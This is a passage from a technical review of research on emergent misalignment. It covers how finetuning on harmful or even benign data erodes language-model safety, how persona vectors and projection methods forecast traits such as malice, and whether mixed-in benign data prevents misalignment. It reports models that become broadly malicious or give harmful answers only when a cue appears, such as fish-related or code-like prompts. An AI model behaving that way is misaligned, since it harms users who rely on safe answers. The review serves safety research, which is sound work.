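These results seem to conflict with evidence that protective data should resemble what it protects against. Epifano's corrected medical answers, for instance, reduced misalignment more than ordinary chat did. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on instructions in one style raises attack success most for harmful requests in that style, so safety examples in that style might protect best. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), mixing safety examples into mathematics data cut attack success to nearly 0%, but those examples resembled the test requests rather than the mathematics problems.

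Both ideas could be right, because the studies differ in when the model sees the safety data and in which requests they test. What the model learns from safety examples unlike B may survive later finetuning on B, but it may give little protection against harmful requests phrased like B. Safety examples that resemble B cover those requests, but finetuning on B can overwrite what the model learned from them unless they are mixed into the finetuning data.

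An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying three things:

- whether the safety examples resemble B
- whether the model trains on them before B or together with B
- whether the harmful test requests resemble B

If low similarity is better in general, the least similar examples should work best in every condition. If overlap can both expose safety training to loss and protect it, the least similar examples should work best when safety training comes first, and the most similar should work best in mixtures tested on requests that resemble B. The subsets would need the same size, variety, answer length and share of refusals. Each condition would also need several seeds and a score taken before the model trains on B.

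The experiment also needs a filler control, and Fraser and colleagues provide a good candidate. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, then finetuned the same model on them. This damaged safety far less than finetuning on the original answers did. A likely reason is that the model makes only small errors on its own answers, so the gradients are small.

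### Newer models

Later work has mostly retested similarity to harmful data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different amounts of safety training. Full finetuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised their attack success rates from 6.2% or lower to between 63% and 83%. The examples that He and colleagues' gradient approach ranked least similar to harmful data gave rates of 53% to 55%. Compared with random examples, those chosen by another gradient method gave a lower rate on two versions but a higher one on the third (70.6% instead of 63.4%). Similarity therefore still helped somewhat to predict how severe the damage would be, but every set of examples caused severe damage. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, He and colleagues' least similar Alpaca examples had given a rate of only 3.8%.

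The training method had a larger effect than the choice of examples. On the standard version of Llama-3.1-8B, 100 Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 75.4% with full finetuning and 2.4% with LoRA. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model can still recognise harmful requests after benign finetuning, but that recognising them no longer leads it to refuse.

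Representations may still hold useful information about the risk. *DataShield* (2026) reports that shifts along a direction associated with compliance help identify benign examples that weaken safety on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that similarity at the starting weights can miss the danger entirely. Suppose safety depends only on a weight $w_2$, and the finetuning loss is

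$$L = -w_1 - c\,w_1 w_2$$

At (0, 0) the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step leaves $w_2$ unchanged. After training for a time $t$, $w_1$ is about $t$, which creates a slope of $-ct$ along $w_2$, and $w_2$ has drifted to about $ct^2/2$. If the damage to safety is proportional to the square of this drift, it grows as $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the early part of training. Their proof assumes that the finetuning loss bends the training path towards the weights that safety depends on. They found that checking this assumption in real models would take too much computation.

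Springer and colleagues tested a simpler score, which measures how far finetuning moves the weights in directions that strongly affect safe answers, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. With full finetuning, the score was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical and financial advice than for ordinary benign data, but it didn't clearly separate the harmful Alpaca subset chosen by gradient matching from the benign data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. They present it as a way to assess risk in advance, but it can only be computed after finetuning because it uses the resulting weight changes.

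## Predicting which traits each dataset teaches

Two datasets can have similar representations and still push a model in opposite directions, so we can't reliably predict from similarity alone whether they will reinforce or counteract each other. We can use trait directions to distinguish these cases. For example, if we know which direction in the hidden states corresponds to malice, we can check whether a dataset's answers lie further along it than the answers the model would have given before finetuning.

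### Extracting a persona vector

The best-known trait directions are the persona vectors from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). The method needs only a trait's name and a short description. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and for malice the steps are:

1. Write one instruction that tells the model to be malicious and another that tells it to be harmless.
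2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for malice and for coherence, and discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the hidden states at one layer over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over all the answers in each group.
5. Subtract the harmless average from the malicious one:

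$$v = \bar h_{\text{malicious}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

If the two averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), then $v$ is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives (0.8, 0.6). The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the subject of the questions, but leaves other differences between them. If the malicious answers also tend to be shorter, the vector will partly encode answer length.

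To check whether a vector affects behaviour or merely accompanies it, researchers usually steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the vector to its hidden states while it answers. In Anthropic's tests, steering with the malice vector made models describe unethical acts, and steering with the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user.

A vector can steer a model without having exactly the right direction, though. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B, an open model, at points throughout its pretraining, and found usable ones only 0.22% of the way through. The earliest vectors steered the finished chat model even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. A forecast can therefore use a vector extracted before finetuning, but a vector that steers well could still rank datasets badly.

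### The projection difference

To forecast what a dataset teaches, Anthropic compared its responses with the model's own. For each prompt $x_i$, let $y_i$ be the training response, $y_i'$ the response the model gives before finetuning, and $a$ the hidden state averaged over the response. With $\hat v$ as the persona vector scaled to length 1, the projection difference of dataset $D$ is

$$p_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat v \cdot \left[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\right]$$

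Suppose the harmful medical answers in dataset A average (5, 4) and the model's own answers to the same questions average (3, 2.5). The difference is (2, 1.5), and projecting it on (0.8, 0.6) gives A's projection difference, 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5. If the chat answers in dataset B differ from the model's own by (−0.4, −0.3), B's projection difference is −0.5. Replacing harmful answers with correct ones changes the projection difference but not the centroid of the prompts.

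Subtracting the model's own answers matters because a dataset teaches little if the model would have answered the same way anyway. It also removes much of the effect of the prompts, since a question about poisons may shift hidden states towards malice whatever the answer is.

Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets designed to induce malice, sycophancy or hallucination. One of these datasets contained mistaken answers to mathematics problems, and it induced all three. Datasets with higher projection differences tended to produce more of the corresponding trait. (The traits also correlated strongly with how far finetuning had moved the hidden states along each vector, but nobody can measure that movement before training.)

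A second test used a million real conversations with chatbots. The researchers finetuned separate models on the samples with the highest projection differences, the samples with the lowest, and a random selection. The high samples increased the trait compared with the random ones, and the low samples usually reduced it. This held even after another language model removed samples that openly showed the trait. The random samples serve as filler, so the result supports the sign of the forecast as well as its size. But the researchers didn't mix the low samples with a harmful dataset, as a test of counteraction would require.

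### What the projection leaves out

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the projection difference from gradients. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of the hidden state with respect to the weights, and $g$ the slope of the training loss with respect to the hidden state. One plain gradient step on a training example changes the projection on a test prompt by about

$$-\eta\; v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top\, g$$

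Two approximations then remove the gradients. The first replaces $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top$ with the identity matrix. The second replaces $-g$ with the difference between the hidden states for the training answer and for the model's own answer.

The matrix product describes how a change learned on the training prompt carries over to the test prompt. It corresponds to the similarity term in the earlier factorisation of the gradient into similarity and error. Replacing it with the identity assumes that every learned change carries over fully to every test prompt.

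Tests by Kowal and colleagues suggest that this assumption can make predictions less reliable. They finetuned models on datasets that were half benign and half flawed, used several methods to rank the examples by their expected effect on malice, and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. Projection methods did better than standard gradient-based influence functions when the training data was close to the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. They were much less reliable on mistaken mathematics answers, which are further from the test questions. The advantage of projection methods is speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

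Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the malice score was about 1% for the whole dataset and roughly ten times as high for the top examples alone. The other examples had evidently been weakening the effect, but without a filler control we can't tell how much of the weakening was dilution.

### From one dataset to a mixture

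The natural extension to a mixture is a weighted sum. If dataset $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the examples, then

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

The sum follows from arithmetic, because a projection difference is an average over examples. Adding the effects on behaviour, however, assumes that the trait changes in proportion to $p_{\text{mix}}$, at the same rate for every dataset, and that the datasets don't interact.

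In the example, a half-and-half mixture of A and B has a projection difference of (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1.0. If the filler's projection difference is zero, A with filler has 1.25. Suppose each unit adds 12 percentage points of misalignment. The forecasts are then rises of 12 points with B and 15 with filler, so B's counteraction is 3 points. In general, with $c$ points per unit,

$$C(B \to A) \approx c\, w_B\,(p_F - p_B)$$

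Like the first-order gradient formula, this formula no longer includes A, so the remedy is again to train briefly on A before measuring B. Once the model has started to answer chat prompts maliciously, $p_B$ might fall from −0.5 to −2.5. The filler must be measured again at the same point, because neutral answers would also differ from malicious ones.

Even if a projection is correct, behaviour may not change in proportion to it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf added a malicious persona to an untrained model's hidden states in five increasing doses, which gave misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Going down one dose lowers the rate by 25.6 percentage points at the top of this range and 0.3 at the bottom, so the same change in projection could look like strong protection in one mixture and none in another.

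### Injecting a dataset's average into the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, published a forecasting method in February 2026 that doesn't require a trait vector. They run the untrained model on each training example and average the hidden states at the last token. They then add a multiple of this average to the hidden states while the same untrained model answers test questions:

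$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\, \bar h_D$$

The changed answers are the prediction of which traits the dataset will teach. In the main tests, Qwen3-14B trained on text that taught a hidden preference, such as liking pandas, even though filters for keywords and meaning had removed anything related to it. The table shows how often the model then named the preferred thing when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

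| Preference | Before finetuning | After finetuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the fourth has the wrong direction.

In a control run, finetuning on normal data with no hidden preference lowered the rate to 0.8%. The rate after finetuning on the New York dataset was 2.6 points higher than in this control, so the forecast correctly predicted the direction of the effect specific to that dataset. It did not predict the large fall that both kinds of finetuning caused.

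The way α was chosen makes all four forecasts look better than they would in practice. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" meant the highest rate, the forecast could never be lower than the rate before finetuning, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Someone forecasting an untested dataset would need to fix α in advance, and large values don't work because the model produces repetitive nonsense at about α = 3.

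The method was less convincing on safety. The same model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts before finetuning and 41.85% after training on harmless instructions that included safety topics. Adding the dataset's average with α = 1 raised the rate to 43.25%, but subtracting it raised the rate to 46.00%. Because both increased harm, the direction's sign does not help predict whether training will make the model more or less safe. On instructions without safety topics, only adding the average had much effect at these strengths. Finetuning on secure code caused the largest actual rise, to 47.85%, although its forecast was lower than for either set of instructions.

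Wang, Xu and colleagues tested datasets made entirely of biased examples and left mixtures for future work. If a tenth of a mixture's examples were biased, they would contribute only a tenth of the average, and the rest would reflect other subjects and formats. The method doesn't subtract the model's own answers, so this background would remain. The method uses less compute than finetuning, taking about 450 seconds on Qwen3-14B instead of 1,700 to 2,500.

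### Predicting many values at once

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by ranking traits instead of predicting the size of each change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) does this for 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. Its test has 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two values, and a statistical model turns the results into one score per value. The study projects each dataset onto a vector for every value, then compares how the values rank by projection with how they rank by actual change.

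The ranking is necessary because a positive projection doesn't by itself mean that a value will rise. Zero is the wrong baseline because a value's vector may have a large generic component that many datasets share. Nadaf found the same problem with gradients. The first training step on ordinary chat favoured prepared misaligned answers over aligned ones (cosine 0.0233) slightly more than the first step on insecure code did (0.0192). Taken at face value, these cosines would make chat the more dangerous dataset.

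The correlations between predicted and actual rankings were mostly positive. Text embeddings did surprisingly well, and for supervised finetuning they worked better overall than activations. The exception was buggy code, where training lowered some safety-related values. Activations predicted these changes moderately well, but text embeddings failed because the coding prompts looked harmless. Most of the harm from dataset A also appears outside the subject of its training data, so using the model's activations may be worth the extra effort.

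Refusal is a confounder because, in the original test, the answers that best expressed some values were usually refusals. A model that refused more would score higher on all of these values, so a method that predicted only whether refusals would increase could seem to predict dozens of values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* addresses this with a second test that avoids refusals, but changes in value scores still correlated with refusal, though less strongly. Safety-related values seem to change together, and some of the method's success probably comes from predicting this shared change.

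The choice of comparison answer can also reverse the sign of the projection. In preference training, each prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one. In one harmlessness dataset, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the projection pointed towards safety. But the model became less safe, apparently because even the chosen answers were much less safe than the model's own answers would have been.

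Another experiment split datasets according to their projections. Training on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, made the model safer than training on all of it. Training on only the less safe half of a helpfulness dataset made the model less safe than training on the whole dataset. In both cases, removing the opposing half strengthened the change, even though the model trained on less data. This suggests that the two halves counteract each other, but replacing the opposing half with neutral conversations would show how much of the effect is dilution.

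The weighted sum explains the result less well when only the opposing half remains. This half produced weaker and less predictable changes, not the clear change in the other direction expected if the two halves behaved like positive and negative numbers. The same study found it easier to make one model safer than to make it less safe, using the same pairs of answers with the choices swapped. The effect of a projection may depend on its direction as well as its length.

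### Side effects on other traits

A dataset that teaches one trait usually changes others too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured these side effects for 24 traits in three models. They induced one trait at a time, using several methods, and scored the model on all the others. The typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. The table shows how well different predictors ranked the side effects of supervised finetuning.

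| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same finetuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The side effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The last row is a problem for any forecast based on the angle between two persona vectors, because that angle is the same whichever trait the model is trained on. Even if training on spite changes a model's reasoning style, training on that style may not make the model spiteful.

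A practical alternative is to use a system prompt to instruct the untrained model to answer as B does, then measure its malice directly. This requires no vectors, so a projection method should estimate B's effect on malice more accurately to justify the extra work.

Training for some pleasant traits also strengthened undesirable ones. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62. Dataset B could therefore reduce malice while making the model more willing to help with a crime, and a projection on the malice vector alone would miss this. Hunter and colleagues also found changes that occurred regardless of which trait they trained, which is another reason to subtract a filler run. They ran each combination only once, so individual side effects are less certain than the overall pattern.

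### Forecasts from reading the data

A language model that makes predictions just by reading the dataset is another baseline for any method based on hidden states. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether finetuning would increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. An increase counted only if it was larger than the drift from benign finetuning. Some datasets mixed harmful examples into ordinary post-training data, with the harmful examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of the mixture.

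Leading language models forecast poorly when asked directly. Their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is random guessing. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a real increase than to a case without one. Chen and colleagues reached 0.801 by splitting the task into steps. One model reports harmful patterns in the dataset, and another rates how strongly and broadly these push towards misbehaviour. A simple regression then combines the ratings with how often each failure usually appears and how prone the target model was to it before finetuning.

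The test set contained only models and datasets that the regression hadn't seen, and the models were stronger than those in its training set. This makes the test demanding, but the benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions rather than ordinary conversations. It also can't measure counteraction directly, because it doesn't include a filler run for each mixture. It is still a useful baseline. A projection difference would be worth including if adding it to the regression raised the AUROC above 0.801.

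### One shared persona or several directions

A single malice vector will work for every dataset only if different kinds of harmful data push the model in roughly the same direction. Two papers from 2026 reached opposite conclusions on whether they do.

Nadaf argues for a structure shared across domains. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because only the instruction changed, the difference in hidden states came only from the description of the speaker. For each of four domains, including medicine and code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 1 for identical subspaces and 0.0008 for random ones.

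Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the hidden states throughout finetuning on harmful data. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. This is strong evidence that the subspace matters, because the experiment intervened in training and included a control.

It isn't clear what the removal prevented, however, because the model also stopped giving the harmful answers it was being trained on. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The model may need the subspace to learn from bad answers at all, not just to spread the harm to other subjects. The random subspace probably also carried less of the model's normal activity, and Nadaf didn't run a control matched for this. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after finetuning, misalignment fell by about a third. All these results come from a single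 model.

Li and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment depends on the data. They extracted directions from models after harmful finetuning and compared them by cosine similarity. On Olmo-3.1-32B, the medical-advice and financial-advice directions had an average similarity of 0.77, but the medical-advice and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

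Format seems to explain much of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. On Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from the original medical advice and its code version had a cosine similarity of only 0.46.

The correlation of −0.73 between malice and distance from the training data was measured across bins of 20 prompts, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. If the other causes of malice vary independently between prompts, averaging over each bin divides their variance by 20. A correlation of only about −0.23 between individual prompts would then produce −0.73 between bins. Distance could therefore predict average malice over many questions well without reliably predicting it for any one of them.

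Binning and the choice of the best layer don't explain the whole correlation, since it almost vanished without harmful finetuning. Another possible cause is how open-ended the prompts were, because more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data for medical, financial and sports advice. Insecure code didn't show this pattern, yet distance still predicted malice there.

Zhang and colleagues predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores from the prompts' hidden states before finetuning. They had to fit the prediction to scores from finetuned models, so it isn't a forecast for a new dataset. They also found that test prompts whose hidden states overlapped more with those of the training prompts shifted in more similar ways during finetuning. The overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were at layer 32 but only 26% at the last layer,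 so a forecast based on the wrong layer could miss most of the relationship.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because Nadaf's subspaces have four dimensions and two datasets can push a model in different directions within the same subspace. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) lie in the same four-dimensional space but have a cosine of zero. Nadaf also found close agreement between directions in finetuned models, but compared only the medical, financial and sports advice datasets, which Li and colleagues found to be alike. Nadaf did not include code in this comparison, where the disagreement is greatest.

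Finetuning on text that strongly activates a malicious persona doesn't always teach the model that persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated directions linked to misalignment. Many were stories about villains and domination. Finetuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The reason could be the question-and-answer structure or the machine-written style. Zhang and colleagues saw broad misalignment after finetuning on human-written answers to chemistry questions, which suggests that structure matters more.

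For the medical data in the running example, a general malice vector is therefore a reasonable choice, while insecure code probably needs its own. The forecast should also take account of where the test question lies. One option is to restore the similarity that the projection difference leaves out:

$$\text{push}(x) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x)\, p_k$$

where $s_k(x)$ is the similarity between test question $x$ and the prompts in dataset $k$. Suppose that, after a short run on A, the projection differences are 2.5 for A and −2 for B, in equal shares. On a general question with a similarity of 0.4 to A and 0.8 to B, the push is 0.5 × (1.0 − 1.6) = −0.3, away from malice. On a medical question with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.5 × (2.25 − 0.2) = 1.03, towards malice. This would fit the finding by Dubiński and colleagues that misalignment survived on prompts resembling the harmful data, and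 it assumes, like attempts to predict protection from activation regions, that B protects mainly where its own prompts lie. The formula is untested, and it inherits the weighted sum's assumption that effects add up.

### Mixtures of harmful subjects

Nadaf tested additivity directly by mixing harmful data from four domains. If the four datasets had the same projection difference, a mixture would have the same weighted sum as an equal amount of data from any one of them. Nadaf kept the total at 230,447 tokens and measured how much finetuning raised the log-probability of prepared misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

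| Model | Average rise in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Trained on four harmful domains together | 128.2 |
| Weight changes from four separate harmful runs added together | 115.6 |
| Trained on four benign domains together | 115.2 |

The rise was about 13 larger for the harmful mixture than for either comparison. Nadaf calls this superadditive, meaning that the domains have a greater effect together than their separate effects would suggest. The excess is about a tenth of the total rise, well below the size Nadaf had decided in advance would be important.

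The result also depends on the measure. Finetuning also raised the probability of aligned answers, and after subtracting that rise, the difference from the added weight changes falls from +12.6 to −9.2. The difference from benign data stays positive, at +6.3. With two domains, the excess was +6.0 for financial and sports advice and about zero for the two pairs that included code, which fits the evidence that code pushes the model in a different direction.

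In the judged answers, the misalignment rate was 26.9% for the mixture of four harmful domains, an average of 15.4% for single domains, and 1.0% for the benign mixture. The difference between the four-domain mixture and the single domains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). One pair, code and financial advice, reached 41.0%, even though its log-probabilities had shown no interaction.

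## Predicting whether benign data will protect against harmful data

Nadaf combined harmful subjects with one another. In the running example, the second dataset is harmless and is meant to stop bad medical advice from making the model broadly malicious. Developers can try this by interleaving, or spreading benign examples evenly through the harmful finetuning set. Interleaving often works well on the standard questions. Several studies from 2026 try to explain when it fails, and at least two use the model's hidden states.

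### How much a little benign data achieves

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér and colleagues, has the most systematic tests. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice. The benign data were harmless requests with helpful answers from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic instruction dataset. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, each asked in three formats.

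| Benign examples added | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| 54 (1%) | 1.4% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| 270 (5%) | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 1,080 (20%) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 2,700 (50%) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Dilution explains very little of this. All 5,400 harmful examples stayed in the training set, and adding 270 benign ones cut the rate by 78% to 95%. But each figure comes from a single run, and there was no filler control, so perhaps any neutral text in a chat format would have cut the rate as much.

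Incoherent answers could also account for some of the improvement at the higher doses. With 20% benign data, the medical model's misalignment rate fell by 16.6 points while its share of incoherent answers rose by 17.1. But with 5%, misalignment fell by 15 points while incoherence rose by only about 2. On Qwen2.5-32B, incoherence hardly changed at any dose, and 20% benign data reduced medical misalignment from 35.4% to 3.2%.

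The benign data did not reduce the narrow harm. With 5% benign data, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 52.0% of new medical questions, compared with 51.7% without any. In the running example, we should therefore expect dataset B to protect people who ask about other subjects, but not those who ask about their health.

### Which benign examples protect best

Kaczér and colleagues also tried to choose benign examples that would protect more than a random sample. They scored each example $d$ by how much harder its answer is to predict for misaligned models than for the aligned one:

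$$s(d) = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

$L$ is the average loss per token, and the bar is an average over several models misaligned by finetuning on other harmful datasets. The small constant ε keeps answers with almost no loss from dominating the ranking. If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.6 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.6. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so the method selects answers by their perplexity gap between the aligned and misaligned models.

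In terms of the earlier factorisation of the gradient, the score is higher for answers whose errors grow more under harmful training. It has no similarity term, so it can't show which test prompts an example will protect.

At a dose of 5%, the selected examples did better than random ones on all four datasets with the 7B model. The medical rate fell to 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for random examples. On the 32B model, the selected examples did better for code and medicine but slightly worse for law and security. At a dose of 20%, they did better on all four.

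These results depended on removing refusals, which often had high scores because misaligned models rarely refuse. With the refusals left in, 5% of selected data was much worse than random data on the 32B model for the three kinds of advice (for law, 13.8% instead of 3.2%). A refusal may be very unlikely under a misaligned model yet have little effect on how the model answers an innocent question about boredom.

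In another variant, which is a good test of gradient forecasts, Kaczér and colleagues kept random benign prompts but had the original model write the answers. The average gradient on a model's own sampled answers is zero at the starting weights, because the model already gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. A first-order forecast made before training would therefore predict that this data has no effect. But on the 32B model, 5% of it lowered medical misalignment from 35.4% to 11.4%, almost exactly the same as with answers from other models (11.3%). The protection must come from errors that appear only after training on A begins, which supports measuring B's gradient after a short run on A.

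Benign data can also repair a model after harmful finetuning. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred benign samples were enough to restore alignment. However, differences in answer length can make such repairs look faster and more lasting than they are.

### Why studies of interleaving disagree

Benign data helped much less in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where adding chat data barely reduced misalignment. Misalignment rates were highest for risky financial advice and lowest for bad medical advice. The share of coherent answers was similar with and without chat data, so a change in coherence doesn't explain why misalignment persisted.

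*Activation Oracles* (2025), a study of models trained to explain other models' activations, reports nearly the opposite result for chat. Its harmful finetuning sets were 50% chat, and the resulting models showed minimal misalignment on unrelated questions, except for Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice. Both studies therefore found financial advice unusually hard to counteract. A forecast based only on how well B covers the test questions would miss this difference between harmful datasets, because B and the questions are the same whichever one is used.

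Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a limited amount of alignment data. Including the data in the training mixture was not enough to prevent misalignment. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions on that data worked better than more sophisticated methods, though every method traded some capability for alignment. Protection therefore depends on how training uses the benign data as well as on its content.

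*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines this disagreement using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It found that no single property of the benign data explains the conflicting results. Much of the conflict came from the test, whose standard questions are short. Lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment at both model sizes, so two teams could train identical models and reach different conclusions about interleaving because one asked longer questions.

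The same study found a region in the model's activations that predicts whether a set of benign data will prevent emergent misalignment. Rewriting benign data so that it fell inside the region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. This is the closest published result to predicting from representation geometry whether one dataset will counteract another. It is also stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the data.

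Only the abstract is public, and it contains no rates and no definition of the region. If the researchers found the region by comparing datasets that worked with datasets that failed, they need to test the predictor on datasets they didn't use to find it. Rewriting a prompt to move its activations also changes its length and wording, so a good control would rewrite the same data just as heavily without moving its activations into the region.

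### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment conditional when it appears only if the prompt contains a cue, meaning wording that resembles the training data. In their clearest example, they had GPT-4.1 write poisonous recipes for fish dishes and ordinary recipes for other dishes, then finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. None of the finetuned models gave misaligned answers to generic questions.

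They also asked versions of the questions that mentioned fish or the sea. The table shows three they selected, for GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes.

| Question | Generic version | Marine version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

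The rates are low, but a developer who used only the generic versions would have concluded that the benign recipes had prevented the harm completely. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

Mixtures of insecure code and chat showed a stronger effect. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, misalignment under a code-like instruction was 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1. With 90% insecure code, it rose to 43% for GPT-4.1. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1's misalignment stayed at or below about 2%. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad security advice.

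Dubiński and colleagues suggest that finetuning on harmful data can lower the loss either by making the model worse in general or by making it worse only when certain features, such as code templates, are present. Ordinary chat data contains no code templates, so it penalises only the general change.

### Putting benign answers in harmful contexts

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) treats conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. In a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary requests, medical situations occur only with bad answers. A model finetuned on this mixture can therefore learn to associate bad answers with the situation a user describes, even when the user asks about something else.

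A small linear model shows the problem. Let $c$ be 1 if a prompt describes a medical situation, let $r$ be 1 if it asks for medical advice, and let the model's tendency to answer badly be $w_c c + w_r r$. The harmful examples have $c = r = 1$ and a target of 1, and the ordinary requests have $c = r = 0$ and a target of 0. Any weights that add up to 1 fit both datasets exactly. Gradient descent from zero sets each weight to 0.5, so a general question from someone who mentions an illness scores 0.5. No amount of ordinary data changes this. Adding examples with $c = 1$, $r = 0$ and a good answer forces $w_c$ to 0 and $w_r$ to 1, so the model answers badly only when asked for medical advice.

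ContextLift creates such examples automatically. It uses a simple text rule to copy the opening sentences of prompts in the finetuning set, up to the first request, and attach them to benign requests whose answers stay the same. In one example, a user complains of security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from *Frozen*. No one has to label the harmful data or know its subject.

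Mai and Kaczér tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice and 1,080 benign ones. On the standard questions, 34% to 38% of answers were misaligned without any defence. Generic benign data reduced the rate to 1.9% for security, 2.9% for law and 5.6% for medicine. They then put one sentence about the user's situation, such as a remark about changing passwords, before each question. The table shows the resulting misalignment rates.

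| Benign data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half generic, half exact copies of them | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half generic, half copies with an everyday situation added | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half generic, half copies with a situation from the harmful set (ContextLift) | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

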